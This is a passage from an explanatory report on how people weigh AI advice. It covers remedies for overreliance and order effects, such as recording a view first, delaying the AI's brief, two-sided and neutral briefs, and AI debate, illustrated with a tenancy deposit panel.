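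A person's recorded confidence helps predict whether they will resist a conflicting AI answer. In the experiment with 27 people, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 42%. If someone at the lowest confidence would switch 80% of the time, someone at the highest would switch about 31% of the time. Resisting because of confidence is sensible only if confident people are usually right. These participants rated their confidence at 3.66 out of 5 on average, but got nearly two-thirds of the puzzles wrong.

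For amounts, the panel can avoid some of this by combining the two figures with a formula. In the earlier example, the lay member typically misses the right amount by 150, the AI typically misses it by 100, and their errors are unrelated. A member who wrote 300 and gives the AI's 600 a weight of 0.40 ends at 420, and across many cases will typically miss by about 98. With the best weight, 0.69, the answer is 507 and the typical miss is about 83. The calculation works only if the 300 is the member's own figure, so the member has to record it before seeing the AI's. The panel also needs a reasonable estimate of how far each typically misses, which won't be available for a new system.

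### Letting another person settle disagreements

If people are poor at deciding when to give way to an AI, a procedure can remove that decision. Berger and colleagues propose one in which a person and an AI judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, another person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides.

This gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and an AI, except that the second person works only when needed. Let each person be right in 70% of cases and the AI in 80%, with unrelated mistakes. The final answer is right when:

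- the first person and the AI are both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56
- the first person is right, the AI is wrong and the tiebreaker is right: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098
- the first person is wrong, the AI is right and the tiebreaker is right: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168

The total accuracy is 82.6%, and the tiebreaker is needed in the 38% of cases where exactly one of the first two is right. When people in the ten datasets disagreed with the advice, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. If the first person instead sees the AI's answer and reacts the same way, the total accuracy is 75.4%, which is lower than the 80% the AI would achieve alone.

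Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure by pairing people who had judged the same cases without the AI. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving one person AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and about 4.5 on average. The gain is smaller than in the example because people and AI tend to find the same cases difficult. Tiebreakers chose the right answer 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% when it was wrong. People who had received the AI's advice were better at stopping its errors, rejecting wrong advice in 80% of disagreements. The procedure was still more accurate overall because right advice was much more common than wrong advice.

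The comparison sets two people and an AI against one person and an AI, so adding a second person to any procedure would probably produce some of the improvement. Between 22% and 49% of cases needed a tiebreaker, depending on the dataset, which means substantial extra work. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the best and most expensive experts for these contested cases. Pairing a weak first judge with a strong tiebreaker produced the largest gains.

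The procedure did badly when people had little ability to judge the question. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time, while the AI was right 87%. A tiebreaker who is guessing will overrule an accurate AI in about half of all disagreements. Giving people the AI's help directly worked better in three of the seven conditions in which they saw its explanations or its accuracy.

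The deposit panel already has three members, so it could try this without hiring anyone. One member and the AI would each decide who caused the stain, and a legally trained colleague would read the file only if they disagreed. The disadvantage for the tenant is that only one human would have read the letter when the member and the AI agreed.

### Time, habit and people with no view

Recording a view first takes time, though perhaps not much. In the study by Everett and colleagues, doctors spent an average of 688 seconds per case in the person-first group and 631 in the AI-first group, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six person-first doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, that group's average was 723 seconds, and the gap of about a minute and a half was statistically significant. That much extra time is reasonable for a disputed deposit of 1,000, but it is a lot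 to add to a question typed into a search engine.

People may also put less care into their own first answer once they have learned to trust the AI. A registered trial at the University of Stavanger, *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (2026), tests whether earlier good advice makes people more likely to follow bad advice. Some managers received helpful AI advice on two business decisions after giving their own answers, while others made the same decisions without AI. On a third decision, everyone answered first and then received plausible but misleading advice to finish a failing project because so much money had already gone into it. The trial can't show whether asking for the person's view first works better than giving the AI's view first, because both groups answered the third question before seeing the AI's advice. It has finished collecting data from 102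 eligible managers, about half its target of 200, but has published no results.

Some people have no view yet. Someone who searches online for who has to pay for a stained carpet may know nothing about deposits, and forcing them to guess would give them a starting point based on no evidence. The form therefore needs an "I don't know" option. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, people almost stopped giving that answer once they could see an AI's response, so asking beforehand may be the only way to find out that somebody didn't know.

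On the deposit panel, an "I don't know" from a member who has read the whole file counts in the tenant's favour. If the same member then reads the brief and becomes sure that the tenant did it, the panel can ask which fact in the brief changed the member's view, and then look for that fact in the file.

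## Remedy two: delaying or withholding the AI's argument

A panel can also protect its members by holding the brief back while they start on the file, without making them record anything. Designers have four ways of doing this. They often go under one name, "friction", but they work differently:

| Version | What the lay member does meanwhile | Why the first push should weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Timed wait: the brief appears after a fixed delay | Looks at the photographs and perhaps starts to guess | The brief has to compete with the guess |
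| Advice on request: the brief stays behind a button | Works on the file until stuck, and may never click | The member may have an opinion before asking |
| Evidence or questions without a conclusion: the software points out "carpet marked" or asks how old the carpet is | Works out what the fact means | There is no verdict or figure to start from |
| Adaptive support: the software chooses between a full brief, part of one and nothing | Depends on the case | The brief is missing when the AI is likely to be wrong |

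### A 30-second wait and a button

Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt doctors' snap judgments. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied this idea to AI assistance. It reports the carbohydrate experiment mentioned under the first remedy, in which people also had to choose a replacement for the ingredient. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. In the wait condition, people saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the AI's suggestion appeared. In the on-request condition, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

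The published figures pool these two designs with the one in which people answered first. The researchers found no detectable differences among the three, but each person tried only two of nine designs, so roughly 45 people used any one of them. These are the results for picking the right ingredient:

| | Suggestion visible at once | Wait, button or own answer first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
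| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right over all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Holding back the AI's suggestion reduced overreliance, but when the suggestion was wrong, people still did much worse than people who had no AI. Accuracy over all questions hardly changed.

Users found the slower designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though chance could explain those differences. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the systems they trusted and liked least, which may give companies that sell assistants a reason to avoid those systems.

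Buçinca and colleagues worried that these designs would mainly help people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) rose from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait. Among people low in it, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. For the ingredient alone, the two groups improved similarly, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26% respectively. Oddly, the people who enjoy thinking were the ones who trusted and liked the slower designs less.

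### Why a wait can fail

A delay only helps if people use it to think. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did writing and advice tasks with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It started to answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, only five described using it productively, for example by rereading the instructions. Another 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

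People also rated the slower answers as more thoughtful, at about 6.1 out of 7 for the two longer waits and 5.8 for the shortest, even though the delay was artificial. Their trust in the answers didn't change detectably, and the experiment didn't test whether they would follow bad advice. Still, a designer who adds a wait to weaken the AI's influence could make its argument seem more thoughtful.

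A fixed wait is also the same for every user, however much they trust the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, argue that people overrely on an AI when they trust it too much and underrely on it when they trust it too little, so an assistant should adapt to its user's trust. When trust is low, for instance, it could offer an explanation so that the user considers the advice more carefully. By the same reasoning, a pause is more suitable for someone who trusts the AI too much than for someone who already ignores its good advice.

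Delaying the AI's argument can also make it the last one the person hears. If the lay member forms a judgment step by step and recency favours the later argument, a panel that moves the brief to the end to protect the tenant will harm the tenant instead. The risk is smaller if the member makes a single judgment after reading everything.

What the member sees during the wait therefore matters more than its length. A spinning icon before the file opens changes nothing, because the member still reads the brief first. If the screen instead shows the photographs, the inventory and a question such as "What would you need to know to decide this?" for thirty seconds, the member at least has a chance to form a competing view.

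### Who asks for advice

A button leaves the timing to users, who differ a lot in how often they click it. The same research group later studied this with a task in which people chose between two sets of exercises for a fictional person. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) describe the work in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, and it reached a journal in 2026. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version, reports that people high in need for cognition clicked to see the AI's suggestion 52% of the time, while those low in it did so only 21% of the time.

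For people who seldom click, the button is close to having no AI. Suppose that the lay member is right in 65% of cases alone, that the AI is right in 80%, and that the member follows any brief they open. Someone who opens 21% of briefs will be right in about 68% of cases, and someone who opens 52% in about 73%, compared with 80% if the brief always appeared. (This assumes that they don't click more often on the cases they would get wrong, which would make the button look better.)

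Over time, reluctance to consult the AI can turn into overreliance. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, describes chess training in which some students could get help from an AI whenever they liked, while the system decided when the others got help. The students with help on demand learned less than half as much as the others. They knew they were relying on the AI too heavily, yet used it more and more. Similarly, a lay member who opens the AI's brief reluctantly in the first week may open it before the file by the third month, so that the AI's argument again comes first.

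### Evidence without a conclusion

An AI can supply a fact and leave the person to decide what follows from it. In one of the exercise problems, Daniel wants to become more flexible, and the choice is between a set with pilates and yoga and a set with running and rope skipping. A full answer recommends the first set because "pilates supports flexibility goals". The explanation-only version gives only the reason, in the hope that people will think harder if they have to draw the conclusion themselves.

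Showing people the AI's explanation without its recommendation didn't protect them when the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, with 316 people, those who saw only explanations overrelied on the AI more than those who saw recommendations with explanations. The researchers hadn't predicted this, so they ran a second experiment with 964 people and found the effect only among those low in need for cognition. Those people also learned more about choosing exercises, so they were probably thinking about what they read.

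One likely reason is that the AI had picked the fact to support its own wrong answer. When it favoured running for Daniel, it pointed out that running would make the most of the intensity he could manage, which was true but had little to do with flexibility. The evidence was still slanted after the recommendation was removed. The deposit panel would have the same problem with the brief headed "Alleged neglect of a carpet". If the software deleted the heading and the final question, the brief would still omit the carpet's age. Evidence without a conclusion is safer if the AI has to list facts that favour each side, or if a person chooses the facts.

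Experiments with partial answers are no more encouraging:

- **Part of the reasoning.** In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected short texts, with an AI's suggested solution in front of them. Giving part of the AI's explanation reduced overreliance compared with giving none, but the full explanation worked better.
- **Reasoning in instalments.** *From Text to Trust* (2025) added a language model's analyses to another AI's predictions of people's incomes and of reoffending. Neither showing the analyses one by one nor showing them together detectably changed accuracy, overreliance or underreliance.
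- **A shorter list of options.** *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2026) builds on systems that restrict a person's choices instead of naming one. With such systems, experts classifying cases have beaten both unaided experts and the AI alone. For the deposit panel, the AI might rule out awards below 100 and above 500. But those limits are numbers too, and anchoring research gives every reason to expect that they would pull the award towards themselves.

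### An assistant that only asks questions

In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company, tested whether an AI assistant that prompts reflection reduces common biases. The participants were 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. One group had no AI. A second could choose to chat with an assistant based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A third had to send the assistant at least one message before answering. A fourth had the same requirement, but BIT had instructed the assistant to ask open questions instead of giving solutions.

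Each scenario came in two versions, and the size of the bias is the difference between people's answers to them:

| Bias | No AI | Advice on request | Advice after a required message | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost: more people keep a worse meeting room if they have already paid 300 for it instead of 30 | 29 points | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias: more people abandon the more reliable route to the airport after one unlucky trip | 32 points | 26 | 10 | 25 |
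| Decoy effect: fewer people choose the cheapest subscription when an extra, inferior option appears | 10 points | 18 | 30 | 17 |
| Anchoring: the median estimate of daily US births rises when a random number is 50,000 instead of 100 | 24,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 or less | 20,000 |

The assistant that only asked questions didn't detectably reduce any of the four biases. Ordinary advice reduced three of them because it gave people the right answer. For example, telling people to ignore money they can't get back makes the point faster than asking about their priorities.

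The decoy scenario shows the opposite danger, because the AI's advice there was incoherent. It correctly explained that the inferior option was there to make the expensive one look attractive, but then recommended the expensive one as the logical choice. People who received this advice were more biased than people without AI. People who received only questions showed a little over half as much bias as those who received the advice, but no less than people without AI.

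Reflection did have one detectable effect. Participants also judged two moral dilemmas, one about switching a runaway train towards one person to save five, and one about pushing a man in front of the train to save them. Among those who read the switching dilemma first, the reflective assistant made the two answers more consistent. BIT thinks the assistant may have led people to notice what the cases had in common.

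All of these comparisons are insecure because many more people dropped out of some groups than others. BIT calculates that in the worst case several of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse. When participants later met similar sunk-cost and decoy problems without the AI, the groups didn't differ, so participants formed no lasting habit from a few minutes of reflective questions. The biases also came from the scenarios and not from an AI's argument. An assistant that gives no conclusion can't bias the lay member towards one, but these results give little reason to expect it to correct a bias from another source.

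### Systems that decide how much to show

In the exercise experiments, Buçinca and colleagues mainly wanted software to choose the right kind of help for each question. They first gave 142 people different kinds of help at random. They then used a learning algorithm on those records to find which kind led to the most correct answers, given the topic, the person's knowledge, their need for cognition and whether the AI was right. Under the resulting rule, the software mostly showed a recommendation or an explanation when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the software showed nothing or, for people low in need for cognition, sometimes a button they were unlikely to press.

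In both experiments, people with this adaptive support were more accurate than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the larger experiment, people low in need for cognition were more accurate with the AI's help than the AI was alone (77% versus 73%). According to Harvard's engineering school, the method improved performance more than any kind of AI support now in use.

That claim needs a large qualification. The software knew when the AI was wrong, because the researchers had planted the errors and fed that information into the system. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A real system has only an estimate of its own reliability, and the benefit depends heavily on how good the estimate is. Take the AI that is right in 80% of deposit cases, and a lay member who is right in 65% alone and follows every brief they see:

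| What the software can detect | Member's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so it always shows the brief | 80% |
| Every wrong brief, and it withholds only those | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 93% |
| Half of the wrong briefs, while also withholding a quarter of the right ones | 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 79.5% |

With the mediocre detector, hiding doubtful briefs works slightly worse than showing them all. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate*, found signs that people learn different ways of using AI help depending on what help they had earlier, so a rule that suits new panel members may not suit them a year later. A member who works out that the software hides doubtful briefs can also start drawing conclusions from a missing one.

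The panel could avoid guessing by never showing the brief and using the AI only to call in a tiebreaker, as Berger and colleagues propose. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, in *Five Degrees of Separation*, tested such a procedure with doctors. It was the most accurate procedure for MRI scans (87%), X-rays (89%) and endoscopy (85%), but for electrocardiograms, showing doctors the AI's advice with the case was more accurate (82%). Here too, the second person may account for some of the benefit.

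### What withholding costs

The biggest drawback is that people lose good advice. In the carbohydrate experiment, the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so we can estimate from the averages how people did on the rest. When the AI was right, people who saw its suggestion at once were right about 72% of the time, and people with the slower designs about 67%. The slower designs raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when it was right. On these rough figures, they improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about 21% of cases (5/24). Many current systems will be more accurate than that on routine questions, though a designer shouldn't assume the same for disputes, such as one about carpets.

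Some people also give up before finishing. In BIT's experiment, 94% of participants without AI finished, compared with 83% of those who could click for advice, 70% of those who had to send a message and 65% of those who got only questions. The assistant took up to ten seconds to reply, and the last two groups typically needed almost ten minutes instead of six. Members of a deposit panel can't leave quite as easily as survey participants, but search engine users can.

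In urgent cases, people may have no time to form their own view. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) cites research in which starting a task alone before getting a language model's help could improve critical thinking, provided people had enough time. A doctor with a collapsing patient does not have that time, and a warning delayed by 30 seconds may arrive too late to help. A designer can exempt urgent cases from the delay. Almost everyone who is waiting thinks their case is urgent, so the designer should decide in advance which cases qualify.

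Finally, people can consult other sources. BIT's groups differed noticeably in how many participants said they had used a search engine or other outside help, although some may have been counting the assistant in the experiment. A lay member who loses patience with the panel's software can photograph the stain and ask a chatbot on their phone. They will get a complete argument within seconds from an AI that hasn't read the tenant's letter, and the panel will have no record of it. If the panel expects this often, it is better to show its own brief late than never.

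## Remedy three: presenting both sides

The panel can have the AI include both the landlord's case and the tenant's in the brief, instead of holding the brief back. The designer still has to choose which side comes first, how much space each side gets, how strongly each is argued, and whether the AI adds a conclusion. A brief with two opposing arguments can also produce its own order effect.

### Three briefs that mention both sides

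Each of these invented briefs includes the tenant's best point, the inventory entry "carpet marked":

| Objection mentioned | Objection answered | Neutral statement |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant should pay 600 for the plant-pot stain. The tenant points out that the move-in inventory describes the carpet as marked. | The tenant should pay 600 for the plant-pot stain. The move-in inventory describes the carpet as marked, but it mentions no round stain, and the photographs show the outline of a pot. | Both parties accept that the carpet is nine years old and has a round stain. They disagree about when the stain appeared. The landlord relies on the outline of a pot in the photographs, and the tenant relies on the words "carpet marked" in the inventory. |

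The first two briefs put the landlord's side first and conclude in the landlord's favor, and the second also gives the landlord most of the space. The third has no conclusion and gives the parties about equal space, but the landlord's evidence still comes first. The software could swap the two halves of the last sentence, or add "On balance, the tenant probably caused the stain", without changing anything else. Only the third brief mentions the carpet's age, which could be worth 300 to the tenant.

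A company selling such software could truthfully say that all three briefs cover both sides.

### Mentioning an objection and answering it

Persuasion researchers call a message two-sided if it includes opposing arguments. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) describes a meta-analysis by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe that separates messages that answer the opposing arguments from messages that only mention them:

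| Two-sided message | Studies | Persuasive advantage over a one-sided message |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the opposing arguments | 42 | r = 0.08 |
| Only mentions them | 65 | r = −0.05 |

If half of all readers ended up agreeing, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that 54% agreed after a message that answered the objections and 46% after a one-sided message. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, found the same ranking in an experiment with 17 messages. Messages that answered the objections persuaded best, followed by those that ignored them, and then those that mentioned them without answering them.

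These studies measured how far a message moved people towards the writer's side, not whether they reached the right answer. So a brief that answers the tenant's objection may look fairer than one that ignores it, but on average it will help the landlord slightly more. A tenant who can't have a neutral brief would be better off with one that mentions the inventory entry without answering it.

The designer can't count on these differences in any particular case. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) combined all 107 studies of one-sided and two-sided messages and found an average difference of almost exactly zero. They estimated that a new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.28 to 0.27.

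They also report that messages with an explicit conclusion were slightly more persuasive than those without one (r = 0.10, from 17 studies), although that effect varied widely too. Leaving out the AI's conclusion will therefore probably make its argument slightly less persuasive. Whether that is good depends on how often the conclusion is right.

### Arguing against the first answer

Readers can also be asked to supply the other side themselves. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this in 1984 with people who held strong views on the death penalty and were reading research on whether it deters murder. Asking them whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction made their evaluations less biased, while asking them to be fair and unbiased didn't help.

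Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer applied the idea to anchors in 2000. They asked car experts to value a used car after mentioning either a high or a low price for it. The price had less influence on experts who first had to say why it might be wrong.

Presenting both sides is different from asking people to think harder. Close attention makes people more sensitive to the quality of arguments, according to *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*. But in *Ordering Proof*, the legal scholar Spottswood (2015) warns that people often use careful thought to defend a conclusion they have already reached. Spottswood cites an experiment by Curtis Haugtvedt and Duane Wegener in which the first message had more influence when the topic mattered to people personally, and the last had more when it didn't. A panel that tells its members to take great care could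 therefore increase the first argument's influence on them.

The panel could instead ask the lay member, who must have read the file first, for two reasons why the 600 might be too high. But if the right amount is 700, reasons for a lower figure will move the award further from it. It is safer to ask for the best reason to go lower and the best reason to go higher, though that may correct less of the anchor's effect when the AI is badly wrong.

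The order in which the member produces reasons may matter. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, found that corrections of misinformation worked less well when people had come up with reasons supporting the false claim. If the landlord's claim is false, a form that begins with "Why might the landlord be right?" could therefore make the tenant's reply less effective.

### A neutral opening statement

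Spottswood would abolish the advocates' opening statements. A neutral person would hear both sides' views in advance, then give the judge or jury a "statement of the dispute" containing the facts the parties agree on and those they contest. The presiding judge could do this in a jury trial, and a magistrate judge or an appointed lawyer could do it in a trial without a jury.

The neutral person would also propose the order of witnesses, starting with uncontroversial ones. In a civil case, a coin toss would decide which side called the first partisan witness, and the sides would then alternate. The parties could agree on a different order, and either could object that the proposed order gave the other a significant advantage.

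Spottswood rejects the simpler option of giving one side the first word and the other the last. This is because nobody knows how large the advantages of going first and going last are, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

Spottswood expected the first speaker to have the advantage in a typical trial, whereas most of the trial-order experiments have found recency. The proposal still makes sense for openings, where the case for primacy is strongest. But a neutral opening may only postpone the problem. Spottswood notes that when both sides gave weak openings in Pyszczynski and Wrightsman's experiment, jurors followed the first strong witness instead.

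An AI version for the deposit panel could work like this:

1. The landlord and the tenant each tell the AI which facts they accept and which they dispute.
2. The AI drafts a statement with the agreed facts in the order they happened, followed by the disputed questions. It includes no arguments and no proposed award.
3. Both parties check the draft, and a panel member settles any disagreement about the wording.
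4. Each panel member reads the statement, then the inventory, the photographs and the invoice, and finally the two letters.
5. The software chooses at random which letter each member sees first.

Randomizing the order separately for each panel member matters because a single coin toss for the whole panel makes the procedure fair on average but doesn't make any one decision more accurate. In the belief-adjustment example with two arguments of strength 0.6, the final belief was 0.32 or 0.68 depending on who spoke last. A coin toss brings the average across panels to 0.5, but each panel still ends up 0.18 too high or too low.

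Spottswood mentions Heather Elliott's suggestion to try a case twice, once in each order, with half the jury at each trial, and then bring the halves together to decide. This would be very expensive with live witnesses but costs almost nothing with a written file, although a panel of three can't split evenly.

An AI that writes the neutral statement can't argue for a side, but it still chooses what to include. If it tends to describe stains as damage, the list of disputed questions will describe them that way too. Spottswood worried that a human neutral might systematically favour one side. A biased AI could affect every panel that used the software, whereas a biased human would affect only the cases they handled. The main protection is that the parties check the statement, but this fails if the tenant doesn't realise that the carpet's age is relevant.

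Spottswood hadn't tested the procedure and proposed a pilot in a few federal district courts to compare outcomes, costs and litigants' satisfaction. One agreed statement should take about half as long to deliver as two opposing ones, but the parties might spend the time they saved arguing over its wording. Even one extra round of letters is a significant expense in a dispute over 1,000.

### Reading AI arguments for both answers

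Several experiments have given people opposing AI arguments on questions with known answers. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims that scientific papers had settled, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks do.

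In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the person could question either. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. Everyone gave an answer before and after:

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Two AIs on opposite sides | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One AI, right about half the time | 61.4% | 60.0% |

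People were clearly more accurate with opposing arguments than with a single unreliable AI adviser. Most of the advantage came from people with mainstream views, who became less accurate with the single adviser. Among sceptics, the difference between the two procedures could be due to chance.

People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after they heard both sides. The Brier score measures this as the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The average was 0.231 with two AIs and 0.335 with one. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so people who heard one AI did worse on average than if they had said 50% every time.

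The comparison would look different with a more reliable adviser. The published figures imply that people with the single AI ended up right about 84% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, and people react to it in the same way, their accuracy is

0.37 + (0.84 − 0.37) × p

This reaches 70% when p is about 0.7. A single adviser that was right more often than that would have helped people more than two opposing AIs did. Many current systems exceed 70% on settled factual questions. Presenting both sides without a conclusion is therefore most attractive when the AI is often wrong, when its accuracy is unknown, or when someone with a stake in the answer has chosen what it argues for.

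*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a similar experiment on obscure technical developments, including the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments, and the researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who had a single AI adviser, a change that could be due to chance.

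The 16-point rise probably overstates the benefit. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some improvement was likely on a second attempt. At the end, the two groups were only about nine points apart. Among people who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. Discussing the question with other participants afterwards didn't raise accuracy further.

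Neither experiment shows which side should come first. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that 369 readers of AI debates were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the order was the same every time a story was used, so differences between the stories could explain the gap.

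In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), the second debater had the advantage when two AIs took turns. The second debater could read and answer the first one's argument, so the advantage isn't purely an effect of order. The deposit software can remove it by having the AI write each party's case without seeing the other party's, then giving each party a reply.

Giving both sides equal space doesn't guarantee that their arguments will be equally strong either. The same paper reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their prior beliefs. An AI that has concluded that the tenant caused the stain may write a stronger case for the landlord, even if it follows an instruction to give each side 150 words and no verdict. A designer can look for this by asking people who haven't seen the file to rate the two arguments, but a gap in the ratings may also mean that one side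 has better evidence.

### When a language model reads both sides

If the panel also uses a model to weigh the two cases or condense them into one brief, the order in which the model receives them can affect what the panel reads, as it did in the research on summaries of several news articles.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave models opposing legal arguments in 15 appeal cases that had divided the real judges. Reversing the order of the two sides changed the verdict in 11% to 58% of trials across 20 models and settings. Three of the 20 consistently favoured the side presented first and five the side presented second, so there is no general rule about whether a party should want to go first or second.

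Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Suttle and Lillis measured how often each model gave its most common verdict when it saw a case without arguments. If that share is p, two runs of the same case will disagree at most 2 × p × (1 − p) of the time on average. The last column below applies this formula to four of their models:

| Model | Verdict changed when the order was reversed | Gave its usual verdict without arguments | Expected disagreement between identical runs |
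|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11% | 92% | Up to 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18% | 97% | Up to 6% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 26% | 94% | Up to 11% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 72% | Up to 40% |

Gemini's changes may just be ordinary inconsistency. Claude's and Qwen's are harder to explain that way, and GPT-5 nano was about as consistent as a coin toss. The comparison is rough because a model may be more or less consistent once it has arguments to read.

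The judging models also responded to the quality of the advocacy. When the strongest AI advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on which model was judging. Each advocate argued for both sides across the cases, so the merits of the cases can't explain the difference. A landlord with a better chatbot than the tenant's could have an advantage before an AI judge.

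Wording can greatly change how much a small model favours the document it reads first. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Google's Gemma 4-e4b two short documents that recommended different answers. The model favoured the first document in all ten versions of the test. Moving an answer from the second document to the first multiplied the odds that the model chose it by between about 1.4 and 5.9, depending only on how the documents were phrased. The preference was stronger when the documents were identical except for the answer, so a strictly symmetrical template might make order matter more, even though it looks like the fairest design.

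Labels describing the source, such as "official guideline" or "team update", had about four times as much influence as position when the two conflicted. The deposit software should therefore call the letters "landlord's letter" and "tenant's letter", not "inspection findings" and "tenant's complaint". Fitch used only 13 pairs of words and one model, so the exact numbers won't carry over to other systems.

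A designer can guard against position effects by running the model twice, once with the arguments in each order. If the two verdicts agree, the panel can use them with somewhat more confidence. If they disagree, the software should report that the model gave no stable verdict, instead of picking one of the two.

### False balance

The main objection to presenting both sides is that some questions don't have two comparable sides. Giving equal space to a well-supported answer and a poorly supported one can make the evidence look evenly divided, a problem called false balance.

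The COVID-19 experiment gives a rough idea of the risk. Rahman and colleagues found that among people who began with strong confidence, 13.1% of those who were right changed to the wrong answer after hearing both AIs, while 33.3% of those who were wrong changed to the right one. Suppose the same rates applied to a question that 90% of confident people already answer correctly:

0.90 × (1 − 0.131) + 0.10 × 0.333 ≈ 0.82

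Accuracy would fall from 90% to 82%. On these figures, presenting opposing arguments lowers accuracy once more than about 72% of people are already right. The true threshold is probably higher, because the false side is often hard to argue convincingly on questions that most people get right. Still, a search engine that gave equal space to both sides of every settled question would lead some people to abandon correct beliefs.

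Defenders of two-sided presentation reply that each side should get space in proportion to its evidence. *A systematic review of communication interventions for countering vaccine misinformation* supports a version of this. It lists telling people about the weight of evidence and the scientific consensus among the promising approaches, while attempts to debunk misinformation had mixed results. It also found that communicating with certainty, without acknowledging uncertainty about a vaccine's effectiveness or risks, could backfire. So an AI can explain why a minority view exists and also tell the reader how little evidence supports it.

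The AI has to weigh the evidence before it can decide how much space to give each side. If it finds the landlord's case three times as strong and so gives it three-quarters of the brief, it conveys that conclusion through the length of the paragraphs. A reader will find that harder to challenge than a sentence such as "The photographs support the landlord more strongly than the inventory supports the tenant". When the AI's judgment affects how much space each side gets, it should state that judgment and give the reason.

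A tenant facing a decision is also entitled to be heard, unlike a fringe theory in a search result. The panel must read the tenant's letter even if it is weak, but the AI need not invent arguments to make it look as strong as the landlord's. A workable rule is to include each party's strongest point and divide the remaining space according to what the file supports.

The AI should apply that rule to each question separately. If the tenant admits in an email that the plant pot leaked, the AI can state the cause of the stain in one sentence of the brief. The amount may still be in serious dispute. If the landlord asks for 600 and the carpet's age suggests no more than 300, the AI should explain both figures fully.

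## Choosing a remedy and testing it

The right remedy depends on the question, and one dispute can contain questions that need different remedies. If the tenant has admitted that the plant pot leaked, asking the lay member for an independent view of the cause wastes everyone's time. If the AI is guessing at the amount, showing its figure first could do real harm.

### Four questions to ask

1. **Is there a correct answer?** "Who caused the stain?" has one, even if nobody can prove it. "Should the city cap rents?" has none that everyone would accept, because people weigh the interests of tenants and landlords differently.
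2. **How often is the AI right compared with the person?** The designer needs a count from past cases of the same kind. A high score on a general benchmark says little about stained carpets.
3. **Can the person form a view unaided?** If people are only guessing, as they were with the fake hotel reviews, recording their views first adds almost nothing.
4. **What does delay cost?** The cost may be a few minutes, a user who gives up, or a patient who gets worse.

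The answers lead to a choice as follows:

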